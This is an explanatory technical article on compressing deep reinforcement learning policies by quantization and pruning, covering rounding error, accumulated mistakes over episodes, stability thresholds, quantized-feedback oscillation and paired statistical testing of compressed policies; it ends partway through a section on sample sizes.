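# Quantization and pruning of deep reinforcement learning policies: effects on returns, stability and robustness

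## Policies, quantization and pruning

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The network receives an observation and picks an action, which earns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the rewards. Researchers have applied the method to video games, robot arms, drones and the control of plasma in fusion reactors. The trained network often has to run on a much smaller machine than the one that trained it, so engineers compress it. Quantization stores the network's numbers in fewer bits. Pruning removes some of its weights or whole neurons. Both change the function the network computes, so they can change which actions it picks.

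Microcontrollers have little memory for a policy network. Most networks leave training in FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format, which takes four bytes per number. A common controller for simulated robots has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the 65,536 weights between those layers occupy 262 kB in FP32. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, give 64 to 256 kB as a common memory footprint for machine learning on these chips, so those weights alone exceed it. At 8 bits they occupy 66 kB, and an 8-bit integer multiplication uses about a twentieth of the energy of an FP32 one. Some policies must also act quickly. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, note that the inner control loop of a robot arm or quadcopter can require a delay of only a few milliseconds, and that fusion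 control allows at most 100 microseconds per decision.

### Agents, episodes and returns

An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles, and its policy maps that observation to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The environment then supplies a reward and the next observation, which depends on the action. In this closed loop, a policy's mistakes affect what it observes next, so errors can build up over an episode, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

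An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, for instance a fall, a lost game or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in it. During training, most algorithms maximize a discounted version,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Kresse and Lampert drop the discount when they evaluate a finished policy, and "return" without further qualification means the undiscounted sum.

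### Actors, critics and the common algorithms

Many algorithms train two kinds of network side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state, and the algorithm uses this estimate to improve the actor. Six algorithms account for most experiments on compressed policies:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates a value for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. It needs a finite list of actions and has no separate actor.
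- A2C (advantage actor-critic) has an actor that outputs action probabilities, and it draws each action at random from them.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) draws actions in the same way but limits how far one training update can move the policy. TRPO, an older relative, enforces a stricter form of that limit.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) has an actor that outputs one definite action, usually a vector of real numbers such as motor torques.
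- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) chooses actions as DDPG does, and trains with two critics, using the lower of their estimates to curb overestimation.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) has an actor that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve over actions. It samples from the curve during training and normally takes the most likely action at deployment.

SAC uses its critics only during training. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, describe a standard SAC setup with one actor, two critics and two slowly updated copies of the critics. Deployment therefore needs only one of the five networks, even before compression. Kresse and Lampert also discard part of the actor after training, a separate FP32 branch for SAC's standard deviation.

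The value network cannot always be discarded. In DQN it is itself the policy, so compressing the policy means compressing the value network. Some actor-critic agents share layers between the actor and the critic. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), for example, uses a single network with one output head for each. In such an agent, only the critic's head can be discarded.

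Mastikhina and colleagues trained SAC with smaller actors from the start, cutting the actor's hidden layers from 256 neurons to 128, 32 and 8. This left 32%, 5% and 1% of its weights, and performance fell across their tasks. Poor data collection seems to be a large part of the cause. When they trained a full-size actor on experience gathered by smaller actors, it performed worse the smaller the actor that had gathered the data. Compressing a finished actor avoids this problem because a full-size network has already collected the training data.

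### Atari and MuJoCo

The experiments repeatedly use two families of test environments, Atari and MuJoCo. The Atari environments are emulated video games in which the agent observes the screen, chooses from a small set of joystick moves, and receives rewards based on the game score. MuJoCo is a physics simulator. In its standard tasks, the agent moves a simulated body with continuous motor commands and observes mostly the positions and velocities of the body's parts. HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid reward forward movement, and HumanoidStandup rewards getting up from the ground. Most researchers run both families through the software library Gym, now Gymnasium. The DeepMind Control suite is a separate collection of tasks that also runs on the MuJoCo simulator.

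Returns are on different scales in different tasks. *The Impact of Quantization and Pruning on Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Lu, Alemi and Rawassizadeh, 2024) reports average returns for uncompressed SAC policies of about 2,500 on Hopper, 10,500 on HalfCheetah and 151,000 on HumanoidStandup. A 500-point loss that would be serious on Hopper would therefore be trivial on HumanoidStandup.

### How quantization rounds a weight

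Uniform quantization replaces each number with a nearby point on an evenly spaced grid. Lam, Chitlangia and colleagues (2019), in *QUARL*, a broad study of quantized policies, use this form:

Δ = (|min(W, 0)| + |max(W, 0)|) / 2ᵇ

q = round(w / Δ)

ŵ = Δ · q

Here W is the group of weights that share a grid, b is the bit width, Δ is the step between neighbouring grid points, q is the integer the device stores, and ŵ is the value that replaces the original weight w.

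If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, a range of 2.0, 8-bit quantization rounds them to multiples of 2.0/256 = 0.0078. A weight of 0.37 is 47.4 steps from zero, so it rounds to 47 steps, or 0.367, an error of less than 1%. With 3 bits, the step is 2.0/8 = 0.25. The same weight is now 1.48 steps from zero and rounds to one step, or 0.25, which is about a third smaller. A weight of 0.10 is 0.4 steps from zero and rounds to zero.

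Coarse rounding therefore also prunes weights. Rounding to 3 bits sets every weight between −0.125 and 0.125 to zero, while rounding to 8 bits does this only to weights within 0.004 of zero. If the weights in the example were spread evenly over their range, 3-bit rounding would remove one in eight. Trained weights tend to cluster near zero, so the actual share is usually higher.

At 3 bits, the formula produces nine integers, from −3 to 5, but three bits can encode only eight. Implementations therefore clamp the integers to the permitted range, here −3 to 4. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) gives the other common convention, which divides the range by 2ᵇ − 1, giving a step of 0.286 in this example. An integer offset, called the zero point, aligns the available codes with a range that is not centred on zero.

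Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) distinguish rounding error from clipping error in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*. Rounding error never exceeds half a step, while clipping error affects values beyond the end of the grid and has no such bound. A wider grid clips less but has larger steps, so accommodating one outlier can increase the rounding error of the other weights. In the example, a single weight of 7.2 would widen the range to 8.0 and the 3-bit step to 1.0, and the weight of 0.37 would also round to zero. Giving each channel of a layer its own range limits this effect to the channel that contains the outlier.

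Rounding the weights alone saves storage but leaves the arithmetic in floating point. To use integer arithmetic, the device must also quantize the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Nagel and colleagues write each weight as a scale s_w times an integer and each activation as a scale s_x times an integer. Both scales then move outside the sum that a neuron computes:

y ≈ s_w · s_x · Σ (integer weight × integer activation)

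The hardware multiplies and adds only integers. It holds the running total in a wider format, typically 32 bits, so that the sum does not overflow.

### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the values in a trained network to lower precision without retraining it. It takes little compute, and 8-bit policies often keep their return, so it is a sensible first attempt. The ranges of the weights are easy to compute because the weights are fixed, but activations change with every observation, and there are two ways to set their ranges.

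With static ranges, the engineer calibrates the network by running sample observations through it, recording the activations and fixing the ranges permanently. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, reports that about 100 small batches of data typically suffice for image networks. If calibration finds activations between 0 and 6, the device will later clip an activation of 9 to 6, even if the excess was important. With dynamic ranges, the software recomputes the range for each input while the network runs, so the grid always fits the data, but every step requires extra computation. The choice matters more for a policy than for a classifier, because the calibration observations come from episodes, and the policy's actions determine which observations an episode contains.

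Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training. In the forward pass, the software rounds each weight and activation to the grid and converts it back to floating point, so the training loss reflects the rounded values. It also keeps an FP32 copy of every weight and applies the updates to that copy, because single updates are usually far smaller than a grid step and would be lost if the software stored only rounded weights. In the 3-bit example, the weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.25 until accumulated updates raise its FP32 copy above 0.375, and then it rounds to 0.50.

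Rounding makes gradient descent difficult because it is a staircase function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives as it works back through the network, so a zero would stop the gradient from reaching the weights behind it. The straight-through estimator avoids this by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass only. It uses a derivative of 1 for values inside the clipping range and 0 for values outside.

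*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls the estimator "clearly biased" and credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimated gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed once the signal passes through more hidden layers. According to *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference*, the estimator still often works well in practice, except at extremely low precision such as one-bit weights.

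### How pruning removes weights

Sparsity is the fraction of a network's weights that equal zero. Unstructured pruning increases sparsity by removing individual weights, regardless of their position in the network. The usual method is to set the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero until the network reaches the target sparsity. Small weights usually add little to a neuron's sum, but this is only a rule of thumb because a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that stays near zero.

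Five weights from the earlier layer show how the methods differ. The quantized columns use the steps of 0.0078 and 0.25, with the largest integer clamped.

| Original weight | 8 bits | 3 bits | Magnitude pruning, 40% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.797 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| −0.05 | −0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.102 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1.20 | 1.195 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

In this example, pruning and 3-bit rounding set the same two weights to zero, but pruning leaves the other weights unchanged while rounding shifts all of them. The magnitude below which a weight becomes zero depends on the engineer's chosen target sparsity in pruning, and on the quantization range and bit width in rounding.

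Structured pruning removes whole neurons or channels. Removing a neuron deletes its row in one weight matrix and the matching column in the next, so both matrices become smaller. Halving two adjacent layers of 256 neurons reduces the weights between them from 65,536 to 16,384. Removing 50% of the neurons therefore removes 75% of those weights, so a pruning percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts neurons or weights.

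Unstructured pruning leaves a matrix at its original dimensions, and ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros unless special storage formats and software skip them. Some tools also leave pruned neurons in place. Lu and colleagues point out that PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, masks pruned neurons without removing them, and they chose a separate package that removes them. Any speedup from pruning therefore needs to be measured on the target device.

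### What reliability means for a compressed policy

Policies are usually scored by their mean return over many episodes, but a policy can get worse in important ways while its mean barely changes. Suppose a policy for a walking robot earns 3,000 in every episode and never falls. After compression, it earns 3,000 in 99 episodes but falls immediately in the hundredth and earns 10. Its mean return drops by only 1%, to 2,970. Compression has introduced a failure that is barely visible in the mean, so worst cases need to be measured separately.

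Returns also vary between training seeds. A seed fixes the random starting point of a training run, and the same algorithm with the same settings can produce a good policy from one seed and a poor one from another. Kresse and Lampert train ten policies per setting and report the standard deviation of return across them. A compression method that preserves the average return over ten seeds but doubles the spread makes deploying a single network riskier.

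Clean return is the return without added disturbance, and robust return is the return when sensor noise, a heavier load or another disturbance alters the observations or the physics. Reliability also includes safety properties, which must hold whatever the return. For example, a robot arm must stay out of the area where people stand, or a motor command must never exceed a limit. The reward function may omit these properties, in which case neither clean nor robust return can establish that the compressed policy still satisfies them.

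## How an error in the weights changes behaviour over an episode

### From a changed weight to a changed action

An error in one weight changes a neuron's sum by that error times the input. Pruning a weight of 0.05 whose input is 2 lowers the sum by 0.1. Rounding changes nearly every weight, but many of the errors cancel because some are positive and others negative. For a neuron with 256 inputs, all equal to 1, and the 8-bit step of 0.0078 from the earlier example, the sum would be off by 1.0 if every rounding error had the maximum size and the same sign. If the errors are independent and evenly spread over the possible range, the standard deviation of the total error is about 0.04. With the 3-bit step of 0.25, that standard deviation is about 1.2.

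The later layers carry the error to the output, where its effect depends on the kind of action. Suppose a DQN agent values "left" at 5.00 and "right" at 4.90, so it goes left. The difference of 0.10 is the action gap. If compression raises both values by 0.3, the agent still goes left. If compression lowers the first by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.05, it goes right. Compression therefore either leaves the action unchanged or replaces it with an entirely different one. If no value moves by more than e, the action can change only where the gap is 2e or less.

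Agents that sample their actions, such as PPO and A2C, have no such threshold, because even a small error slightly changes the probability of each action. Continuous actions have no threshold either, because almost any change in the weights of a DDPG, TD3 or SAC actor shifts its output, for instance from a motor torque of 0.500 to 0.497. The share of changed actions is therefore a useful statistic for an Atari agent, but for a MuJoCo agent it would be close to 100%, so the size of the shifts matters instead.

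### What a changed action costs

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that converts changed actions into lost return, the performance difference lemma. It uses the advantage A(s, a) of an action a in a state s. This is the return the original policy would expect if it took action a once and then carried on as usual, minus the return it expects from s anyway, V(s). For an episode without discounting, the lemma reads

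J(compressed) − J(original) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + …]

where J is the expected return and the average E runs over episodes that the compressed policy plays. With discounting, the right-hand side becomes the average advantage divided by 1 − γ.

The proof adds up the advantages over an episode. On average, each advantage equals the action's reward plus the change in V from one state to the next, so every V cancels except the first, which is the original policy's expected return. The sum is therefore the compressed policy's total reward minus that expected return.

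If the original policy is deterministic, steps on which the two policies agree add nothing to the loss in expected return. Suppose a compressed walking policy picks a different action on ten steps, and each change lowers the expected return by 2 points, for a total loss of 20. If one of those actions instead makes the robot fall with 2,500 points still to earn, that action alone loses all 2,500. The number of changed actions is therefore a poor guide to the loss unless we know where they occur.

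The average in the lemma is over the states that the compressed policy visits, which can differ from those the original visits. Comparing the two policies' actions on recorded episodes of the original policy will therefore miss any disagreement in states that only the compressed policy reaches.

### Why most flips are harmless

Suppose an error in the weights changes 1% of a policy's actions, independently of one another. A 1,000-step episode then contains ten changed actions on average, and the probability that it contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If a single changed action ruined an episode, the policy would almost never succeed. By contrast, an image classifier that changes its answer on 1% of photographs loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

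Most flips do much less damage, partly because small errors flip only the actions with small gaps. In a well-trained DQN agent, the gap estimates how much return would be lost by taking the second-best action, so the easiest flips also lose the least return. If the original values are accurate and compression moves none of them by more than e, each flip loses at most 2e. The lemma then limits the total discounted loss to 2e/(1 − γ), or 200e when γ is 0.99. Kakade and Langford quote a nearly identical bound for policies that act on approximate state values. This protection depends on the value estimates being right. It also does not carry over directly to PPO, whose outputs express how strongly the policy prefers an action, not how much return the alternative would lose.

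The other reason is that a policy can often correct a mistake. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, a wrong move while the ball is far away leaves plenty of time to move back, but the same move just before the ball arrives can lose a life.

Real flips are also not independent, because they cluster in states with small gaps. One episode may contain repeated flips if the agent stays in such a state, while another contains none. The share of episodes without a flip can therefore be far higher than the 0.00004 calculated for independent flips.

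### How losses grow with episode length

Work on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, gives a worst case for accumulated mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the imitator's loss can grow with the square of the episode length. A compressed policy is in effect an imitator of the original. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, its extra cost is then at most

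T² · ε

The first mistake can occur at any of T steps, with probability at most ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps, so the loss is at most εT². With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 10,000, which is uninformative because an episode can lose at most 1,000. The bound becomes informative only when ε falls below 0.001. At one mistake in 100,000 steps, it limits the loss to 10.

The square in the bound reflects how mistakes can actually accumulate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model is trained to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. When it has to use its own predictions instead, the expected number of mistakes follows the formula for an error that persists until a second error reverses it. With an error rate of 1% and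 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 475 mistakes, compared with 10 if mistakes had no effect on later inputs.

Ross and colleagues also give a more favourable bound for policies that can recover:

u · T · ε

Here ε is the disagreement rate in the states that the imitator itself visits, and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert recovers within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is. With u = 5, the maximum loss in the earlier example is 50 instead of 10,000. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Tasks of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how far a policy can be compressed before its performance suffers.

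### A stability threshold

A control loop with a single number shows how a small loss of weight can turn recovery into failure. Let x be the distance from a target, such as the tilt of a pole away from vertical. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. A controller subtracts k times x, so the next value is

x′ = 1.2x − kx = (1.2 − k)x

Suppose k = 0.30 is the sum of two connection weights, 0.19 and 0.11. Each step multiplies the distance by 0.90, so the system settles. Pruning the smaller connection leaves k = 0.19, which raises the multiplier to 1.01, and the distance grows without limit. The table starts from x = 1 and includes two intermediate values of k.

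| Remaining k | Factor per step | x after 100 steps | x after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.006 | practically 0 |
| 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.19 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 |

The threshold is k = 0.20. Reducing k from 0.30 to 0.21 only makes the system settle more slowly, but reducing it to 0.19 makes the system fail. A policy network is not linear, but near a target its output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the observation, and the ratio between the two corresponds to k. A pruned policy can therefore keep most of its return as sparsity rises and then lose it abruptly.

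A short test can miss the failure. If the pole counts as fallen once x passes 10, the pruned controller fails at step 232, so a 200-step evaluation would record no falls.

Rounding can remove the same connection as pruning but give a different result. With the 3-bit step of 0.25, the weight of 0.11 rounds to zero, but 0.19 rounds up to 0.25, so the total is 0.25 and the system still settles. The two rounding errors partly cancel, while pruning can only weaken this controller because both connections push in the same direction.

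### Persistent oscillation from rounded observations

So far, the controller has seen x exactly. A network with quantized activations receives a rounded observation, and this causes a different problem. Let the policy see x rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1, written q(x), and let it apply the action u = −1.2 · q(x). Then

x′ = 1.2x − 1.2 · q(x) = 1.2 · (x − q(x))

With an exact observation, this controller would reach zero in one step. With rounding, x − q(x) can be as large as 0.05 in either direction, so x′ always lies between −0.06 and 0.06. The state stays bounded, but starting from 0.37 it runs through

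−0.036, −0.043, −0.052, 0.058, −0.051, 0.059, −0.049, −0.059, 0.050, 0.059, …

When x is within 0.05 of zero, the policy's input rounds to zero and it does nothing, so x grows by 20% per step. Once x passes 0.05, the input rounds to 0.1, and the policy's correction is so large that it sends x to the other side of zero. From then on, x stays between 0.048 and 0.06 away from zero and never settles unless it lands exactly on zero. The motion is also chaotic. Two nearby states that round to the same value move 20% further apart on every step, so a difference of one millionth grows to about 0.01 within roughly 50 steps.

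Kalman pointed out in 1956 that quantizing a stabilizing controller to a finite set of values produces repeating cycles and chaos, according to *The Sector Bound Approach to Quantized Feedback Control* (Fu and Xie, 2005). In *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, Delchamps (1990) proved that no control strategy can make every trajectory of an unstable linear system converge to zero when the measurements are quantized. If the system is not too unstable, some strategies can hold it very close to zero for a long time, but ordinary linear feedback, as in the example, behaves chaotically.

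Delchamps also found that treating rounding as random noise predicts the long-run behaviour poorly. The rounding error depends entirely on the state, so it can push the system in the same direction for many steps. *Networked control systems* (2014), citing Delchamps's work, reports that rounding can give even a system that is stable without control many stable resting points and repeating cycles, so it may come to rest slightly off target.

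The oscillation shrinks with the rounding step. In the example, a step of 0.01 would reduce the limit from 0.06 to 0.006. Stepan, Milton and Insperger (2017) found the same dependence in simulations of an unstable system with delayed feedback, and with small enough steps the motion was practically the same as settling. A slight tremble in a joint may not affect a walking robot, but a positioning task will fail if its tolerance is smaller than the oscillation.

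The policy can also fail because the number of codes is limited. If the observation has only 3 bits, with integer codes from −4 to 3, the largest positive value the policy can receive is 0.3, so its strongest downward push is 0.36. Above x = 1.8, the system's own growth exceeds 0.36 per step, and x escapes. In *Stabilizing quantized feedback with minimal information flow*, Fagnani and Zampieri describe the best result possible with finitely many levels as "practical stabilization". The system moves from a larger region of starting states into a smaller region around the target, but is not guaranteed to reach the target itself.

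Rounding steps that shrink near zero avoid the oscillation in principle. Fu and Xie start from a proof that the coarsest quantizer that can completely stabilize a linear system has logarithmic levels, so its error is proportional to the signal. In the example, if the error never exceeded 80% of x, each value would be at most 0.96 times the size of the previous one and the system would settle. Floating-point formats also have finer steps near zero, unlike integer grids, whose step is fixed. This is one reason to keep observations in 16-bit floating point when a task requires fine positioning, provided that later layers do not round the small differences away.

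### Quantized actions and quantized weights

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses a related error, which comes from rounding actions instead of weights. It covers policies that imitate an expert by choosing from a finite set of actions, as many robot models based on language-model architectures do. For an episode of length T, the lost return can be proportional to T · ε_q even with unlimited training data, where ε_q is the average distance between the expert's action and its rounded version. No imitation method in the broad class studied can avoid this loss in every task. The paper's main upper bound on the loss grows with T² · ε_q. Doubling the episode length therefore doubles the unavoidable loss and quadruples the upper bound.

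The upper bound requires a stable system and a smooth policy. In a stable system, the effect of a past difference in actions fades over time. A smooth policy's action probabilities change only a little between nearby states. Without enough stability, as in the pruned control loop, deviations can accumulate and the bound can become arbitrarily large.

Cao and Xie also construct a case in which a quantizer learned from data has an average error close to zero in the expert's own episodes but causes a large loss of reward. When the policy acts on the rounded actions, it reaches different states and loses a fixed amount of reward per step, however small the average error is. This happens even though the system is stable and the original expert is smooth. Dividing the action range into small bins is safer because it limits the error in every state, including states the expert never visits.

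These results do not apply directly to quantized weights. Rounding an action to bins of width 0.01 changes it by at most 0.005 for any observation, but the effect of rounding a weight on the action depends on the observation and all the later layers, so the bit width alone does not give a useful limit. The lesson about averages probably still applies. A small average change in action on the original policy's recorded observations does not rule out large changes on other observations. A certified robustness bound is stronger evidence because it covers every observation in a given region.

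### How far exploration noise protects a policy

Errors in one state may carry over to the next, but Lam and colleagues argue that policies tolerate them better than this suggests. Agents usually train with random variation in their actions so that they try out alternatives. A policy that collapsed after any slight deviation would earn poor returns during training, so learning favours policies that can recover. Training with this noise should therefore lower u in the bound u · T · ε.

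Lam and colleagues' results mostly fit this explanation. Across four algorithms and a range of tasks, 16-bit and 8-bit post-training quantization changed average returns by about 2% to 5%. Some returns rose, including a DQN agent's score on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which went from 1,433 to 2,024. Lam and colleagues suggest that a little rounding noise can regularize a policy. But the DQN agent for Breakout scored 214 before quantization, 217 at 16 bits and 78 at 8 bits. The experiments did not compare policies trained with different amounts of noise, so they don't rule out other explanations, such as wide action gaps.

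The argument is plausible at 8 bits because rounding the final output causes a small error compared with the exploration noise. In a separate set of experiments, Lam and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 to the actions during training. If actions range from −1 to 1, rounding the final output to 8 bits changes it by at most 0.004. At 3 bits, the maximum is 0.125, which is comparable to the noise. Earlier layers add their own errors, so the exploration noise should be compared with the total change in the action.

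However, a controller that tolerates noise may not tolerate a consistent error. In the control loop with k = 0.30, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action makes x fluctuate around zero indefinitely, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. At x = 0.23, pruning the smaller connection changes the action by only 0.025, a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, yet the system diverges because the missing connection weakens every correction. The noise does not cause divergence because it pushes in both directions and averages out.

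Exploration noise during training should therefore protect a policy best when compression changes its actions by less than the noise did, the changes vary in direction, and the task allows recovery. Accumulated error should outweigh this protection when the system is close to a stability threshold, when the error is always in the same direction, or when one mistake ends the episode. Long episodes increase the risk in all three cases. Accumulated error may explain the results for Lam and colleagues' drone-navigation policies. At 8 bits, the largest policy's success rate fell from 86% to 75%, and the smallest policy's fell from 60% to 45%.

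## Setting up a comparison that can detect a loss

A fall in success from 86% to 75%, as in the largest drone policy, could come from compression or from chance. If each version had flown only 100 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 0 to 22 percentage points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true drop. A comparison can detect a loss only if the interval is narrow compared with the loss.

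### Compressing frozen policies and pairing the results

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the policy from several seeds, ten if the budget allows.
2. Freeze each trained policy, including any statistics it uses to normalize observations.
3. Compress every frozen policy with the same settings. Take any calibration data from episodes that the test will not reuse.
4. Run the original and the compressed version of each policy from the same list of starting states.
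5. For each start, subtract the original's return from the compressed version's. Average these differences within each seed, then report every seed's value, the overall average and its confidence interval.

The subtraction removes luck that both versions share, such as a difficult starting state or a poor training run. If each version's returns have standard deviation σ and the two sets of returns have correlation ρ, the variance of a paired difference is

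2σ²(1 − ρ)

compared with 2σ² for unrelated runs. At a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the variance to a tenth.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested pairing on a simulated economy, training government policies with and without a basic income from the same 22 seeds. Correlations between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the paired interval for the change in a wealth-inequality index ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as unrelated widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. A lightly compressed policy should correlate at least as strongly with its original, because both come from the same training run. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the interval wider.

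Starting states can differ even when both versions use the same seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends separate random-number generators for the agent and the environment. With a shared generator, one version may draw more random numbers than the other, for example because its episode lasts longer, and all later episodes then start differently. Resetting the environment's seed before every episode prevents this.

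Methods that compress a policy during training don't produce a fixed uncompressed policy to compare against. An engineer can still train one FP32 policy and one compressed policy from each seed, but the two runs diverge from each other, so their returns are likely to be less correlated and the comparison needs more seeds.

### Variation between seeds and between episodes

An engineer testing one compressed policy for one robot needs many episodes of that policy but no other training seeds. If the goal is to apply the same compression settings to future policies, the test needs policies trained from many seeds, because the loss can vary from one trained policy to the next and even 10,000 episodes of a single policy cannot reveal that variation.

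Suppose a test uses S seeds and E starting states per seed. Let σ_s be the standard deviation of the true loss between seeds, and σ_e the standard deviation of the paired differences between episodes. The variance of the average difference is then

σ_s²/S + σ_e²/(S · E)

With σ_s = 100 points and σ_e = 500, five seeds and 100 starts per seed give a standard error of 50 points. Increasing the starts to 10,000 per seed only reduces it to 45. Spreading the original 500 pairs of episodes over 20 seeds reduces it to 32.

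*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies a fuller version of this formula to 60 training runs of agents in a small grid world. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate. When each run was instead scored pass or fail on whether the agent had learned the task, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variation between runs, and detecting the same gap required about a hundred seeds. A compression test should therefore keep each seed's score, not just count how many seeds pass.

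*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point difference without pairing requires about 99 seeds per version if scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, the same calculation gives about ten pairs. Researchers typically run 5 to 20 seeds, according to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), so pairing may determine whether an ordinary experiment can detect such a loss.

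### What each measure can miss

The table shows the earlier walking policy, whose compressed version falls in one of 100 episodes and earns 10 in that episode. It also includes a version that loses 30 points in every episode.

| Measure | Original | 30 points lost every time | One fall in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 3,000 | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| Interquartile mean | 3,000 | 2,970 | 3,000 |
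| Average of the worst tenth | 3,000 | 2,970 | 2,701 |
| Episodes without a fall | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The mean is the same in both cases. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so the fall does not affect it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it for a different purpose, summarizing runs across many tasks without letting a few extreme scores dominate.

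A bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty in a summary statistic. Software draws a random sample from the existing runs, allowing the same run to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. If there are several tasks, it samples runs separately within each one. In a study of 26 Atari games, this method gave good intervals with ten runs per game but ones that were too narrow with three. In a compression test, the software should sample whole seeds so that each original policy stays paired with its compressed version.

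The interquartile mean can also hide failed training runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on a simple navigation task ended with very low returns. Reporting the worst seed's return can expose such failures, but at a 5% failure rate, a set of ten runs contains none about 60% of the time. The worst return also tends to drop as the number of seeds grows, so it is comparable only between tests that use the same number of seeds.

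The average of the worst tenth of episodes (conditional value at risk) is more sensitive to bad episodes. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of measure to MuJoCo policies, with 30 training runs per task and 30 episodes per finished policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median returns but ranked relatively poorly on both the spread between episodes and the worst-case average. A high-scoring policy may therefore have bad episodes even before compression, so a compression test should measure how much they change. The worst-tenth average is noisy, however, because 100 episodes supply only ten values for it.

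Success rate is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how well the policy succeeds. If a robot reaches its target more slowly after compression, the trial still counts as a success. Small samples can also be misleading. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, yet the second still has an estimated 11% probability of being better.

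Action agreement is the share of logged observations for which both versions choose the same action. For continuous actions, the usual substitute is the average distance between the two actions. Measuring agreement requires no new episodes, but agreement has to be extremely high to guarantee anything about success. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that the success rates of two deterministic policies can differ by at most the expected number of disagreements per episode, because policies that choose the same actions under the same environmental randomness produce identical episodes. With 99.9% agreement over 1,000 steps, the expected number of disagreements is 1, so the bound is uninformative. With 99.99% agreement, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. The bound doesn't help with continuous actions.

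Average distances can be misleading too. *ActQuant* (2026) compares two methods of quantizing a robot policy to about 2.5 bits per weight. The policy succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes with one method and 6 with the other, yet the worse version's actions were on average only 12 to 13% further from the 16-bit original's, both early and late in the episodes. In *Think Before You Distill* (2026), researchers restored the full-precision action in selected states during a quantized robot policy's episodes. Success rose substantially when they chose the states where the quantized and full-precision actions differed most, but not when they chose states where the difference was small. A log of action differences should therefore include the largest values as well as the average.

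### How many episodes a test needs

The required number of episodes depends on the size of the drop and on the power, which is the probability of detecting the drop if it is real. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

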